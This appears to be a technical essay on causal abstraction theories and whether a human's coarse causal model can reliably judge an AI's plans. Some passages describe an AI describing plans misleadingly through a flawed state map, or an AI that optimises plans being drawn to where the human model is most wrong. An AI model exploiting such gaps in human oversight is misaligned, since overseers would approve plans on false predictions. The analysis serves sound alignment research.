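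Tau-abstraction rules out the pill example because, under ω_τ, "gave the pill" can no longer stand for a larger set of acts. It rules out the luck example because no fine state corresponds to bad luck, and the constant map from people to thermostats because that map is not onto. If someone's values mention things with no counterpart in the AI's model, such as luck, there is no tau-abstraction. This is better than a state map that returns a reassuring constant, but it leaves open what the AI should do about those values.

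The context map must be onto, so that every context in the coarse model has a fine counterpart. Otherwise the coarse model could behave arbitrarily in the unmatched contexts. This condition can look too strict, since a human may be unsure about possibilities that the AI has ruled out. *Neural Causal Abstractions* considers the same condition within a more demanding definition and concludes that it makes no practical difference. If two models agree on all counterfactual probabilities, one can rewrite their outside factors so that the condition holds, without changing those probabilities.

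### What a tau-abstraction guarantees

A tau-abstraction prevents the modeller from making the human's model look right by choosing a convenient distribution or a convenient translation of the AI's actions. If T←1 is on the coarse list, at least one listed fine intervention must have T←1 as its counterpart, and all such interventions must lead to the same coarse outcome for each person. So the value that the human places on "set T to 1" is correct whichever of them the AI uses, provided that her probabilities match the actual mix of people. The same-outcome requirement was the missing condition for trusting her 0.5 in the cholesterol case.

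Her model doesn't meet it, and no coarse model with these variables could meet it if both drugs are allowed. Both drugs correspond to the coarse intervention T←1 but have opposite effects, and T←1 has only one result in each coarse context.

Much of this protection comes from the induced map alone. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) also defines a version for models with a fixed probability distribution. It keeps ω_τ but requires only that outcome distributions match, not that the models agree in every context. The two cholesterol models satisfy this version if the list contains only the diets, whether or not anyone's cholesterol switches. The models fail it if either drug is added, because ω_τ pairs the drug with T←1, for which the coarse model predicts the wrong rate of disease. A trial of diets and drugs could detect that failure. So this version may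 be more useful for checking an AI's plans against a human's values, unless the human also cares about how the same person would have fared under a different plan.

### What the modeller still chooses

The modeller still chooses which interventions to allow on the fine model. Beckers and colleagues explain that she has to, because some fine interventions set only part of what a coarse variable summarises. They add that some coarse interventions may not make sense either, such as changing a gas's temperature while keeping its pressure and volume constant under the ideal gas law.

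If the list of allowed interventions is too short, unrelated models can still match. If only the diets are allowed, the earlier reading of them as the two settings of a thermostat's dial can be extended to a tau-abstraction. Let τ map a state to one where the room matches the dial if L, H and D obey the disease equation, and to one where it doesn't otherwise. Every thermostat state then has a counterpart in the disease model, and assigning diet 1 corresponds to turning the dial high. Neither diet breaks the disease equation, so the room always matches the dial, as it does in the thermostat model. If the context map sends each person's usual diet to the dial's usual setting, all three conditions hold, and value transfer goes wrong as it did before.

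This example isn't in the literature, but it follows from the definition. Adding the two drugs to the list wouldn't reveal the problem, because they don't break the disease equation either. An intervention that gave people the disease directly would reveal it. Nobody would choose this τ by hand, but a program searching for state maps that satisfy the definition might well find one like it. Whoever transfers the values therefore needs an independent reason to think that τ means what it appears to mean.

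If the list of allowed interventions is too long, it can exclude useful models. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* gives a fine model in which X₃ is the sum of X₁, X₂ and some noise, and a coarse model that keeps only X₁ + X₂ and X₃. The coarse model correctly predicts X₃ whenever someone fixes the sum. But it isn't a tau-abstraction if the list also includes setting X₁ alone. That intervention leaves the sum free to take any value, so it counts as doing nothing in the coarse model, even though it changes the sum's distribution.

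The same paper shows how a person can misread a tau-abstraction. Its fine model has one variable, equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and its coarse model has two independent fair coins. The state map sends the four values to 00, 01, 10 and 11, and people may set the fine variable to any of them. Setting it to 1 corresponds to setting both coins to 0. But someone who notices only that the second coin is now certain to show 0 may think the action set just that coin, and so expect the first coin to remain random when it also shows 0. The coarse model is accurate only for someone who knows the full coarse intervention that corresponds to each action.

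This leads to a more general objection in the paper. An intervention map specifies which coarse intervention corresponds to a given fine one, but not which actions in the world count as the fine one. Answering that with a still finer model raises the same question. The paper accepts that this regress stops for neural networks, where it is clear what it means to set a neuron's activation. By the same reasoning, it is clear what it means to set a variable inside an AI's world model. It may be much less clear which physical action the variable represents, and the human's values concern that action's effects.

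The state map also stops determining the intervention map once interventions can replace an equation with a new rule instead of a constant. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) gives an example in which one fine intervention has two possible coarse counterparts. One makes Y₃ true when Y₁ and Y₂ are equal, and the other when both are true. The rules differ only when Y₁ and Y₂ are both false, which never happens in that model, so either rule fits. An AI would make this kind of intervention if it changed a hospital's prescribing policy instead of prescribing a drug itself.

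Beckers and Halpern accept that some applications need a list of interventions chosen by hand. For other applications, they define a stricter relation, in which the coarse model must support every intervention that its variables allow.

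## Strong and constructive abstraction: every human-level intervention, and a separate cluster for each variable

Beckers and Halpern call this stricter relation *strong abstraction*. The modeller no longer chooses any interventions, because the state map τ and the intervention map ω_τ that it induces determine both lists. A coarse model is a strong abstraction of a fine one if it meets two requirements:

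- Every intervention that the coarse variables allow is the counterpart of at least one fine intervention.
- The coarse model is a tau-abstraction of the fine one when the fine list contains every intervention that has a counterpart.

The first requirement means that every intervention the human can make in her model is matched by some fine-grained intervention. The second means that every fine-grained intervention with a counterpart in her model must be included, even the inconvenient ones. In the cholesterol case, both drugs have T←1 as their counterpart, so both must be included whether or not the AI can administer them, and the human's model fails.

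The match between diets and a thermostat also fails, because the list of interventions now automatically includes giving people the disease directly. Setting D to 1 leaves every combination of dial and room possible, so it corresponds to doing nothing in the thermostat model. But for anyone who would otherwise have been well, it makes the room stop matching the dial, which never happens in the thermostat model.

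Beckers and Halpern don't think every useful coarse model is a strong abstraction. Only the second requirement holds when the coarse variables count the black pixels in the upper half and the left half of an image, and neither holds when they are an object's kinetic and potential energy.

### A bus that two people share

Another of their examples meets only the first requirement. The fine variables X₁, X₂ and X₃ are each 0 or 1 and don't affect one another. The coarse variable Y₁ is 1 if X₁ or X₃ is 1, and the coarse variable Y₂ is 1 if X₂ or X₃ is 1.

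The paper attaches no story to these variables, but here is one that fits. X₁ is whether Ann has a car, X₂ is whether Bob has one, and X₃ is whether the bus runs. Y₁ and Y₂ are whether Ann and Bob can get to work. The induced map gives these counterparts:

| Fine intervention | Possible values of (Y₁, Y₂) | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Give Ann a car: X₁←1 | (1,0), (1,1) | Y₁←1 |
| Take Ann's car away: X₁←0 | (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) | none |
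| Run the bus: X₃←1 | (1,1) | (Y₁,Y₂)←(1,1) |
| Cancel the bus: X₃←0 | all four | do nothing |
| Take Ann's car away and cancel the bus | (0,0), (0,1) | Y₁←0 |

Every coarse intervention corresponds to a fine one, so the first requirement holds. The problem is that cancelling the bus corresponds to doing nothing in the coarse model. If neither person has a car and the bus would have run, both get to work when nothing is done, but neither does when the bus is cancelled. A coarse model gives only one result for doing nothing in each context, so no coarse model with these two variables can match both outcomes.

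Beckers and Halpern make the same point with probabilities. If X₁, X₂ and X₃ are independently 0 with probabilities a, b and c, the chance that Y₁ and Y₂ are both 0 is abc without intervention and ab after the intervention X₃←0. If a, b and c are all 1/2, these chances are 1/8 and 1/4.

If an AI used ω_τ to describe its plans to people, it would report cancelling the bus as doing nothing. As with the drugs, value transfer would still score the outcome correctly, but people would approve the plan based on a wrong prediction.

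The example becomes a tau-abstraction again if the modeller allows only fine interventions that include X₃←0. Y₁ then always equals X₁ and Y₂ equals X₂. The coarse model still covers every coarse intervention, but it now describes only a town without a bus.

### A separate cluster for each variable

Both coarse variables depend on the bus. *Constructive abstraction* rules out this overlap. It is a strong abstraction in which the fine variables divide into separate clusters, one for each coarse variable, and each coarse variable is a function of its own cluster alone. Some fine variables may be left over in a further cluster, which the coarse model ignores. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which proposes this theory as a foundation for interpreting neural networks, calls these variables "forgotten".

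The 99-voter example has this form. Each group total has its own cluster of 33 votes, each advertisement is a cluster by itself, and the winner depends only on the overall total, which is a separate variable in the fine model.

Besides interventions on the advertisements, the induced map covers others, such as setting all 33 votes in the first group so that 20 are in favour. This corresponds to setting the group's total to 20, and any 20 voters will do because the winner depends only on the total. Making voter 3 vote yes still has no counterpart, because it rules out only a group total of 0, and no coarse intervention does that. Beckers and Halpern say that the example becomes a constructive abstraction once the modeller adds the further interventions.

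The state map for total cholesterol also has separate clusters, since T depends only on L and H, but it fails for a different reason. Beckers and Halpern write that clustering variables makes sense only if they "work the same way" under the interventions in question, and LDL and HDL don't. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) gives the corresponding condition for a medical treatment with several versions. A coarse model may merge the versions into a single value, "treated", as long as any given person would have the same outcome under every version.

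A better coarse variable fixes the cholesterol example. Let K be "none" if L and H are both 0, "harmful" if L=1 and H=0, and "protected" whenever H=1. Disease occurs exactly when K is "harmful". A coarse model with A, K and D is a constructive abstraction of the fine one, and it is correct even for people whose cholesterol switches from one kind to the other. The human's utility function carries over, because T is at least 1 whenever K isn't "none". Her model now gives the harmful drug a value of −4 and the good drug a value of 1, as the AI's does, but she has to stop reasoning in terms of total cholesterol.

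### The case for these definitions

Beckers and Halpern call strong abstraction a "clean, powerful relation" between causal models. Like τ-abstraction, it requires no probability distribution. It also requires no list of interventions, so whether it holds depends only on the two models and τ. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful notion in practice, and *Comparing Causal Frameworks* describes it as typically more useful than abstraction without clusters.

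Neither paper discusses human values, but both features would help with value transfer. People checking an AI wouldn't have to argue about which of its possible actions belong on the list, and they could say which part of the AI's model each human concept refers to. In the voting example, "support among young single voters" would refer to 33 particular variables, which someone could examine, or change to see what happens, without understanding the rest of the model.

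### Interventions on part of a cluster

The original definition can reject a variable that predicts disease perfectly, such as K simplified to two values, harmful and not harmful. Setting L to 1 leaves both values possible, since H can be 0 or 1, so it corresponds to doing nothing in the coarse model. But it makes some people ill, so the coarse model is not a strong abstraction. Oddly, the version with three values passes, because setting L to 1 rules out "none" and therefore has no counterpart.

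The averages that Rubenstein and colleagues use fail in the same way, because setting only one of several causes counts as no intervention. Beckers and Halpern call the averaging example a constructive abstraction, but it doesn't meet their definition when there are two or more causes.

Leftover variables raise a bigger problem for value transfer. Setting a leftover variable doesn't directly restrict any coarse variable, so it always corresponds to doing nothing in the coarse model. Strong abstraction therefore requires that leftover variables have no effect on any coarse variable. An AI's world model is likely to contain many variables that people have no concept for but that affect their health or income, and any one of these would prevent a strong abstraction.

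Later papers, including *Neural Causal Abstractions* and Lorenz and Tull's account of constructive abstraction, avoid this by comparing the two models only under interventions that set whole clusters. The two-valued cholesterol variable and the averages both satisfy this version of the definition, and leftover variables may have effects. However, the coarse model has no guarantee when an AI changes only part of a cluster, for example by raising LDL and leaving HDL alone.

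### Does strong abstraction imply constructive abstraction?

Beckers and Halpern conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under "a few minor technical conditions" that they don't specify. If they are right, a coarse model that covers every human-level intervention will have a separate cluster for each human concept. They didn't prove the conjecture, and nobody seems to have published a general proof since.

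*Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024) proves a special case. If both models and the state map are linear and no causal paths cancel each other out, the sets of fine variables that matter to different coarse variables can't overlap.

Englberger and Dhami (2025) claim to have counterexamples in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*. In one, two concepts correspond to perpendicular directions in the plane of two fine variables, A and B, such as A+B and A−B. Setting A alone ties the two concepts together without fixing either, and setting both A and B fixes both concepts. No fine intervention sets just one concept, so the first requirement of strong abstraction fails. The other example puts three concepts into a two-dimensional space, so some combinations of concept values never occur and τ can't be onto. Neither example seems to be a strong abstraction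 as Beckers and Halpern define it, though both bear on distributed abstraction, which first re-expresses the fine variables.

The conjecture has a simpler counterexample if its technical conditions are dropped. Ann and Bob are in a hospital room with two beds. The fine model has three variables: which bed Ann is in (Bob has the other), whether the patient in bed 1 is well, and whether the patient in bed 2 is well. Outside factors determine who gets which bed and whether each person is well. The coarse model has two unconnected variables, Ann's health and Bob's health, and τ uses the bed assignment to match each patient's health to Ann or Bob.

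Swapping the patients corresponds to doing nothing, because it changes neither person's health. Curing whoever is in bed 1 has no counterpart in the coarse model, because it could help either of them. Putting Ann in bed 1 and then curing the patient in bed 1 corresponds to making Ann well. Checking the remaining interventions in the same way shows that the models always agree and that every coarse intervention is covered, so this is a strong abstraction. But Ann's health and Bob's health each depend on all three fine variables, so they don't have separate clusters. Grouping the three variables differently, with some other state map, doesn't produce a constructive abstraction either.

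This example matters beyond the conjecture because any detailed model of the world has to track things that move. "Ann's health" refers to one fine variable when she is in bed 1 and another when she is in bed 2. Value transfer still works, since τ always maps to the health of the right person. Requiring separate clusters would therefore rule out a correct state map.

### Clustering values, matching graphs and matching mechanisms

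*Neural Causal Abstractions* builds a constructive state map in two steps, first grouping the fine variables into clusters and then grouping the values that each cluster can take. In the paper's example, a study records the restaurant, the dish, its grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein, and the customer's body mass index. A food scientist drops the restaurant and clusters the three nutrients into calories, at 4 per gram of carbohydrate, 9 per gram of fat and 4 per gram of protein. Five grams of carbohydrate and five grams of protein both come to 20 calories, so they belong to the same group of values.

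This separation suggests asking people two questions about each concept: what it is about, and which differences within it don't matter to them. Someone trying to build muscle might agree that "calories" covers the three nutrients but still care a great deal whether the calories come from protein, even if the two meals had the same effect on body mass.

The paper also requires that no causal path leave a cluster and come back into it. Suppose a person's concept of prosperity covers both schooling and income, and employment is a separate variable in her model. If schooling affects income through employment, prosperity both causes employment and results from it, so the coarse model has a cycle. Many everyday concepts may have this problem.

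Some work on abstraction uses only graphs, which show which variables affect which but not how. In *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, Schooltink and Zennaro (2024) study cluster graphs, in which an arrow joins two clusters whenever a variable in one directly affects a variable in the other. They prove that these graphs correspond to abstractions that give the right distributions under interventions, use every fine variable and have one-to-one value maps. The result doesn't cover variables like total cholesterol, because one-to-one maps never merge two values.

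Their extension lets the modeller drop variables. Suppose smoking and air pollution both cause tar deposits, which cause lung cancer and shortness of breath, and nobody can measure the tar. If we cluster tar with smoking or pollution, we can no longer intervene on those two separately. If we cluster it with one of the illnesses, that illness becomes a cause of the other. Schooltink and Zennaro instead drop tar, draw an arrow from each cause to each illness, and add a link between the illnesses to record that they share a hidden influence. Because tar affects both illnesses, this works only if the models don't have to agree about interventions on tar.

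For value transfer, comparing graphs would be a simple but rough first check on a person's beliefs about what affects what, since it requires no equations. When the state map merges values, some arrows in the cluster graph may be unnecessary, so her model could lack an arrow without being wrong. Her graph could also be correct even if her variables merge things that she would want to keep apart.

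Lorenz and Tull propose a stronger relation, *mechanism-level abstraction*. Constructive abstraction compares what the two models produce after interventions. Mechanism-level abstraction also matches each coarse mechanism, the rule that produces one coarse variable from its direct causes, with a particular arrangement of fine mechanisms. Running the fine mechanisms and then applying τ must give the same result as applying τ to their inputs and then running the coarse mechanism. Lorenz and Tull prove that whether a constructive abstraction is also mechanism-level depends on how the modeller clusters the variables. According to them, Englberger and Dhami's definition is equivalent to mechanism-level abstraction once corrected.

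The extra condition could matter when people care about how an outcome comes about. Someone who wants a fair trial wants the verdict to result from the jury's weighing of the evidence. With a mechanism-level abstraction, she could identify the processes in the AI's model that make up that step and check whether they are what she had in mind. Such an abstraction could also help when an AI changes a procedure instead of setting a variable, because people could see which step of their own model the change affects. These uses are speculative, and Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions meet the condition.

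## Approximate and query-specific abstraction: accepting measured or limited agreement

Few human concepts would pass the tests described so far. Beckers and colleagues think the same is true of most scientific models. The ideal gas law, for example, is inaccurate for real gases but still very useful. Their main example is a climate study in which Chalupka and co-workers compressed wind speeds and sea surface temperatures across the equatorial Pacific into one coarse variable each. One value of the coarse temperature variable matched what people commonly call El Niño, but the coarse model predicted the effect of wind on temperature only approximately.

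A person's model of the world is presumably no better than this. If so, it makes more sense to ask how large its errors are and which questions people can still answer correctly with it.

### Measuring the error

Beckers and colleagues start with a distance between coarse states, which the modeller chooses according to what matters to her. A researcher who doesn't care about height can give errors about height a weight of zero. For value transfer, the natural distance is the difference in the human's utility. In the cholesterol example, mistaking a sick person for a healthy one with the same total then counts as an error of 5. (Strictly, a distance must also separate states that she values equally, but by as little as one likes.)

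For a context u and an allowed intervention i, the error is the distance between τ(Fine(u, i)) and Coarse(κ(u), ω_τ(i)). A tau-abstraction requires these two states to be equal. Each pair of a context and an intervention has its own error, and the paper combines them in several ways, always using the context map κ that gives the best result:

- **No probabilities.** Take the largest error over all contexts and interventions. If it is at most α, the coarse model is an approximate abstraction with error α. The error is 0 exactly when the coarse model is a tau-abstraction.
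- **Probabilities on contexts.** Average the error over contexts for each intervention, then take the worst intervention.
- **Chance of a serious error.** For each intervention, find the probability that the error is at least some size β, then take the worst intervention. This suits people who don't mind small errors.
- **Probabilities on methods as well.** For each coarse intervention, average over contexts and over the fine interventions that could carry it out, then take the worst coarse intervention.

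The last version applies when people know roughly how someone will carry out a coarse intervention. In principle, someone could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan almost never does that.

The table applies these measures to the cholesterol example, for a population in which nobody's cholesterol switches from one kind to the other. For the last row, suppose that people who set T to 1 use the good drug nine times out of ten.

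| How the errors are combined | Diets only | Diets and both drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Worst intervention, worst context | 0 | 5 |
| Worst intervention, average over contexts | 0 | 4.5 |
| Worst intervention, chance of an error of at least 1 | 0% | 90% |
| Worst coarse intervention, average over contexts and methods | 0 | 0.9 |

For the harmful drug, the two models differ on disease by 5 in nine cases out of ten, which gives the 4.5. The same calculation for the good drug gives 0.5, and the last row is the weighted average of the two.

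The worst-case measure is very sensitive to rare possibilities. If the fine model includes even one constitution in which cholesterol switches, the error for the diets alone rises from 0 to 5, even if nobody has that constitution. Averaging over contexts avoids this. If 1 per cent of people switch from LDL to HDL when they move from diet 0 to diet 1, and another 1 per cent switch the other way, the average error is at most 0.1.

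The outcome probabilities for both diets can be right in that population, so the human's expected values for the diets are also right. Beckers and colleagues state that the average error is 0 exactly when the outcome distributions match, but this appears to be wrong in one direction. The distributions can match while the models predict different outcomes for individuals, and the measure counts those differences as error. A trial can't observe these differences, so someone who cares only about expected utility would do better to compare the distributions directly.

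The paper contrasts its measures with one that counts the pairs of variables for which setting the first has a different effect on the second. That count is the same whether the risk of disease changes slightly or from 0.1 to 1, so it is a poor guide to anything people value.

### What a bound on the error guarantees

Suppose the distance is the difference in utility, and the average error is at most α for every allowed intervention. The human's model and the AI's then give each intervention expected utilities that differ by at most α. The option that looks best in her model is therefore at most 2α worse than the best option, because her model may overrate the first and underrate the second by up to α each. The paper doesn't discuss utilities, but this follows from its definition.

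In the example, the diets are worth 0.1 and 0.25, so an error below 0.075 would guarantee that she chooses the better diet. With both drugs on the list, α is 4.5 and the guarantee is that she loses no more than 9, which is useless because the best and worst options differ by only 5.

The 0.9 in the last row applies when people choose between the drugs with the stated probabilities. It doesn't guarantee anything about a particular drug, and the harmful drug is still misjudged by 4.5.

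### Wrong equations and wrong concepts

An error can come from the human's beliefs or from her concepts. Beckers and colleagues prove that if an exact coarse model exists and the human's model differs from it by at most α for every context and intervention, then her model is an approximate abstraction with error at most α. This error comes from her beliefs, so she could remove it by learning better equations.

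Errors in the AI's model can grow when τ maps its states to the human's model. If the human's model is an exact abstraction of the AI's, and the AI's model is within α of the truth, then the human's model is within kα of the truth. Here k is the largest factor by which τ stretches a difference between the states that the AI's model and the true model predict. This factor can be large, as in the election with 99 voters, where one wrong vote can change the winner. The bound does not cover how errors build up when an AI revises its model repeatedly.

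Some errors come from the choice of variables rather than the equations. In one of the paper's examples, X₁ causes X₂ and X₂ causes X₃, and the coarse model combines X₁ and X₃ into one variable. That variable and X₂ then depend on each other, so no coarse model without cycles can be exact. Total cholesterol is a similar case once both drugs are allowed, because no equation for disease in terms of T fits both. The human there needs a different concept rather than better probabilities. The three-valued variable K, for example, separates harmful from protected cholesterol.

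Beckers and colleagues also prove that if each coarse variable has its own cluster, some fine model with the same variables but different equations makes the coarse model exact. This holds however large the error is, so it shows only that the human's model would be correct in some imaginable world.

### Being right about a named question

*Neural Causal Abstractions* instead evaluates whether the coarse model gives the right answer to a particular causal question Q, which may be observational, interventional or counterfactual. Q has a coarse counterpart only if it concerns whole clusters and does not distinguish between states that τ merges. For example, a question about carbohydrate alone has no counterpart in the model that replaces the three nutrients with calories.

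A coarse model is *Q-tau consistent* with a fine one if its answer to the coarse version of a question Q equals the fine model's answer to Q. It may be wrong about every other question.

The paper's example is a cancer drug that patients take in two doses. Half of the patients are wealthy. Only they benefit from taking both doses, and they are much more likely to do so. The coarse model ignores wealth and has one variable for the full treatment and one for recovery. It correctly predicts that about 85 per cent of the patients who take both doses recover. If someone made every patient take both doses, only 50 per cent would recover, but the coarse model still predicts 85. Both models predict 10 per cent recovery without any dose. Someone who values recovery and relies on the coarse model would therefore expect universal treatment to save 75 more patients in every hundred, but it would save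 only 40.

The paper extends the Causal Hierarchy Theorem to abstractions. It shows that, without further causal assumptions, a coarse model that matches the fine one on every observational question will almost never match it on interventions. A human who has only observed the world may therefore have a model that is reliable for forecasting but not for judging an AI's plans.

At the other extreme, a coarse model that answers every counterfactual question correctly is a constructive abstraction, provided we can replace either the coarse or the detailed model with another that gives the same answers.

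### Merged states have to act alike

*Neural Causal Abstractions* also gives the *abstract invariance condition*, under which a coarse model can answer every question correctly. Whenever τ merges two fine states, the equations for every cluster must produce the same coarse value from either state, in every context. If the condition holds, the modeller can build the coarse model by running the fine equations on any of the merged states and applying τ to the result. If it fails, no coarse model with those variables can answer every question correctly, unless a different fine model gives all the same answers and meets the condition.

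Total cholesterol fails the condition because T=1 covers both LDL alone and HDL alone. The paper suggests using the difference L − H instead of the sum, which also meets the condition in the cholesterol example because disease occurs exactly when the difference is 1.

However, the difference would be a bad variable for the human's values. It merges having neither kind of cholesterol with having both, since L − H is 0 in each case. She gives the first state a utility of 0 and the second a utility of 1. The condition ensures that merged states have the same effects on the other variables, but value transfer also requires the human to be indifferent between them, which the condition doesn't ensure.

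### Building a coarse model when the condition fails

Xia and Bareinboim point out that people rarely know the true model well enough to check the condition. Methods that compress data, as many AI systems do, will often violate it. They therefore propose *projected abstractions*, which keep the coarse variable and treat the lost detail as chance. Their algorithm takes the fine model and a clustering and works as follows:

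1. Make each cluster a coarse variable and each group of merged values a coarse value.
2. Split each fine variable into a visible part, which the coarse model keeps, and a hidden part, which contains whatever else is needed to recover the original value.
3. Make the hidden parts outside factors.
4. Give each hidden part the probabilities that its possible values have in the fine model, given the coarse value and the direct causes of the cluster. If other outside factors affect both the cluster and its causes, condition on those as well.
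5. Build each coarse equation by recovering the fine values from the two parts, running the fine equations and applying τ.

For T=1, the hidden part is whether the cholesterol is LDL or HDL. Diet is the direct cause of the cluster, and on either diet a tenth of the people with T=1 have LDL. The coarse equation for disease is therefore the one in the human's model.

Xia and Bareinboim prove that the algorithm's model answers every coarse question correctly, including counterfactual ones. So the human's 0.5 for "set T to 1" now counts as correct. The drugs haven't changed, but in the fine model "set T to 1" now means "give the harmful drug with probability 0.1 and the good drug with probability 0.9". The 0.5 is the right value for that lottery but not for either drug, so it doesn't apply when an AI picks one of them.

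The paper's appendix explains that this meaning is a choice. One alternative gives each person the kind of cholesterol she would have had anyway. But half the people on diet 1 would have had neither kind, and once someone has set a person's cholesterol, nobody can observe what it would have been. Another alternative reports the lowest or highest possible chance of disease, which Xia and Bareinboim reject as extreme and unlikely to be what a practitioner means. Someone approving an AI's plans might disagree. If she counts T=1 as disease whenever either drug would cause it, "set T to 1" is worth −4, and she will refuse until the AI names the drug.

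Hidden parts can also require extra causal links in the coarse model. Suppose a third diet produced equal amounts of LDL and HDL among people with T=1. Their chance of disease would be 0.5, so the coarse model would need an arrow straight from diet to disease, although in the fine model diet acts only through cholesterol. Xia and Bareinboim prove that these extra arrows are necessary in general. They also trained neural networks on coloured images of handwritten digits, reducing each image to "light" or "dark". The network without the extra arrow failed to learn the correct effect however much data it had, while the network with the arrow learned it with less error than one that used the full images.

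### When this is enough for values

Limited agreement has a strong case when the decision is narrow. In the cholesterol example, the expected utility of an option is

P(T ≥ 1) − 5 · P(D = 1).

To compare two diets, the human's model therefore needs to be right about four probabilities. A trial can check all four without anyone having to decide which constitutions are possible or whether T would pass a stricter definition. Q-tau consistency on those four questions is enough for a system that may only assign approved diets.

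This approach depends on knowing the questions in advance, including questions about the AI's methods as well as the outcomes. Once the AI can use drugs, the questions must include the chance of disease under each drug, but her model can't tell the drugs apart. More questions are also needed if she comes to care about new things, such as counterfactual harm.

The error of an approximate abstraction has to be small for the interventions the AI will use, which may not resemble those on which people measured the error. A low average error over past practice is particularly weak evidence, because an AI that searches for high-scoring plans may be drawn to the cases where the coarse model is most wrong. For the same reason, a projected abstraction is a sound guide only if the AI carries out each coarse instruction using the mix of methods that the model assumes. An engineer could enforce this by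 having the AI choose its method at random with those probabilities, but it would then give the harmful drug to one patient in ten when it could have given everyone the good one.

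## Which human-level interventions the correspondence must respect

Whether the human's cholesterol model passes has depended each time on the list of interventions. The model is exact if the list contains only the two diets, but it misjudges one of the AI's drugs badly. Someone who studies gases or elections can choose a list to suit her purpose. When an AI acts on a person's values, there are at least four candidates:

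- interventions that people can carry out, such as assigning a diet
- interventions that the AI can carry out, which include the drugs
- interventions that people's value judgments mention, as in "what if she had been told the risks?"
- every intervention that someone can state using the coarse variables.

The papers on causal abstraction don't compare these lists as a basis for transferring values, so most of the comparison below is my own inference from their definitions.

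### What a short list leaves open

People can test the interventions they are able to carry out, and their concepts developed around those interventions. But if the correspondence must respect only these, very different coarse models can pass. For example, in a rival to the human's model of cholesterol, total cholesterol T has no effect on disease, and an outside factor that varies with diet influences both T and disease. If we choose the probabilities to fit the earlier table, the two models agree completely about the diets.

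| For people on diet 0 | Her model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disease with no further intervention | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chance of disease after T←1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Expected value of T←1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

When the two diets are the only interventions, both models are exact transformations of the AI's model, so that test gives her no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.9. An even shorter list of interventions rules out fewer models. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* points out that if the only option is to leave a system alone, every causal model that fits the observations is valid.

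The second candidate, what the AI can carry out, covers its plans. It has to include the plans that the AI considers and rejects, because an error in the coarse model could make any of them look best. This list also grows with the AI's abilities. The human's model of cholesterol stops being adequate on the day the AI gains access to the drugs, although neither model has changed. (Some of the AI's actions will have no coarse counterpart at all, which is a separate problem.)

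A value judgment can depend on an intervention that is not among the AI's possible actions. Suppose a patient had a treatment without hearing about one of its risks. Whether someone wronged her may depend on whether she would have refused if a doctor had told her. No plan involves telling her now, but the judgment is reliable only if the coarse model correctly predicts what she would have done if told.

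"Telling her" can also be as ambiguous as setting total cholesterol. Suppose nine in ten patients agree to the treatment after receiving a leaflet, but only five in ten agree after a conversation. A coarse model that learned about "told" from leaflets will mislead the person making the judgment if they have a conversation in mind. The list then has to specify which ways of telling count.

### What a long list rules out

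Strong abstraction covers every human-level intervention that someone can state, so nobody has to guess which questions will come up. But some of these interventions are impossible to carry out or have no definite meaning, and a model can fail because of them.

Beckers and Halpern give the example of a grid of 100 × 100 pixels, each black or white. Someone cares only about the number of black pixels in the upper half (UH) and in the left half (LH). The coarse model has these two counts, each between 0 and 5,000. The halves share the 2,500 pixels in the upper left quarter, so the counts can't differ by more than 2,500.

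Setting every pixel in both halves corresponds to setting both counts at once, but no intervention on the pixels corresponds to setting only UH to 4,000. Under the induced map, such an intervention would have to leave LH free to take any value, but LH can't be below 1,500 when UH is 4,000. Beckers and Halpern conclude that the coarse model is not a strong abstraction, but is a tau-abstraction if the list contains only joint settings.

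Even the tau-abstraction needs an unstated qualification. No grid has UH at 5,000 and LH at 0, so the state map is onto only if the coarse model excludes such pairs from its states. Once they are excluded, setting UH to 0 or 5,000 has a counterpart, but setting it to any value in between still doesn't.

Beckers and Halpern note that a single count of the black pixels in the two halves together gives a strong abstraction. Colouring those pixels can set the count to any value, and the count doesn't overlap with another variable.

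Whether the combined count is good enough depends on the person's values. A grid with only its upper half black and a grid with only its left half black both have a combined count of 5,000. If she likes black pixels in the upper half more than in the left half, the combined count leaves out a difference she cares about. A better solution, which isn't in the paper, is to count the upper left, upper right and lower left quarters separately. People can set these three counts independently, and UH and LH are sums of them. This is a constructive abstraction, and it carries over any values that depend on UH and LH.

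Many social statistics overlap in this way. Young women count toward both employment among women and employment among young people, so "raise employment among women" has no definite effect on youth employment until someone specifies which women. A long list of required interventions rules out a model that treats the two statistics as independent. That is a reason to change the variables, though people may find the new ones less natural. Replacing total cholesterol with K (none, harmful or protected) fixed the earlier example in the same way.

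### Human variables with nothing behind them

In the pixel example, each count exists, and only some combinations of counts are impossible. A person's model can also contain a variable that corresponds to nothing in the AI's model.

Suppose a woman believes that her ancestors watch over the living and are content as long as the family keeps certain rites. Her utility is 2 if they are content, plus 1 if the family prospers. The AI's model includes the rites and the family's prosperity, but no ancestors.

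The state map must assign a value to the ancestors' contentment. If it always returns "content", it isn't onto, and the induced intervention map is also wrong. Every fine state then maps to a coarse state in which the ancestors are content, so doing nothing corresponds to the intervention "make the ancestors content". An AI that used this map to describe its plans would say it was making the ancestors content whenever it did nothing.

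The three ways to make the map onto are to drop the variable, to shrink its range to the single value "content", and to reinterpret it as something the AI's model does contain. The table compares two plans. Under the first, the family keeps the rites and doesn't prosper. Under the second, it sells the land where it holds them, so the rites end and the family prospers.

| Treatment of "the ancestors are content" | Keep the rites | Sell the land |
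|---|---|---|
| Her own model | 2 | 1 |
| Drop the variable | 0 | 1 |
| Shrink its range to "content" | 2 | 3 |
| Reinterpret it as "the family keeps the rites" | 2 | 1 |
| Reinterpret it as "the family prospers" | 0 | 3 |

Dropping the variable and shrinking its range give the same ranking here because she adds the two values together. The rankings can differ if her values interact. If she thinks prosperity is worthless while the ancestors are unhappy, shrinking the range to "content" makes prosperity matter, while shrinking it to "unhappy" makes nothing matter. Dropping the variable isn't well defined in that case, since her utility for prosperity depends on the missing value.

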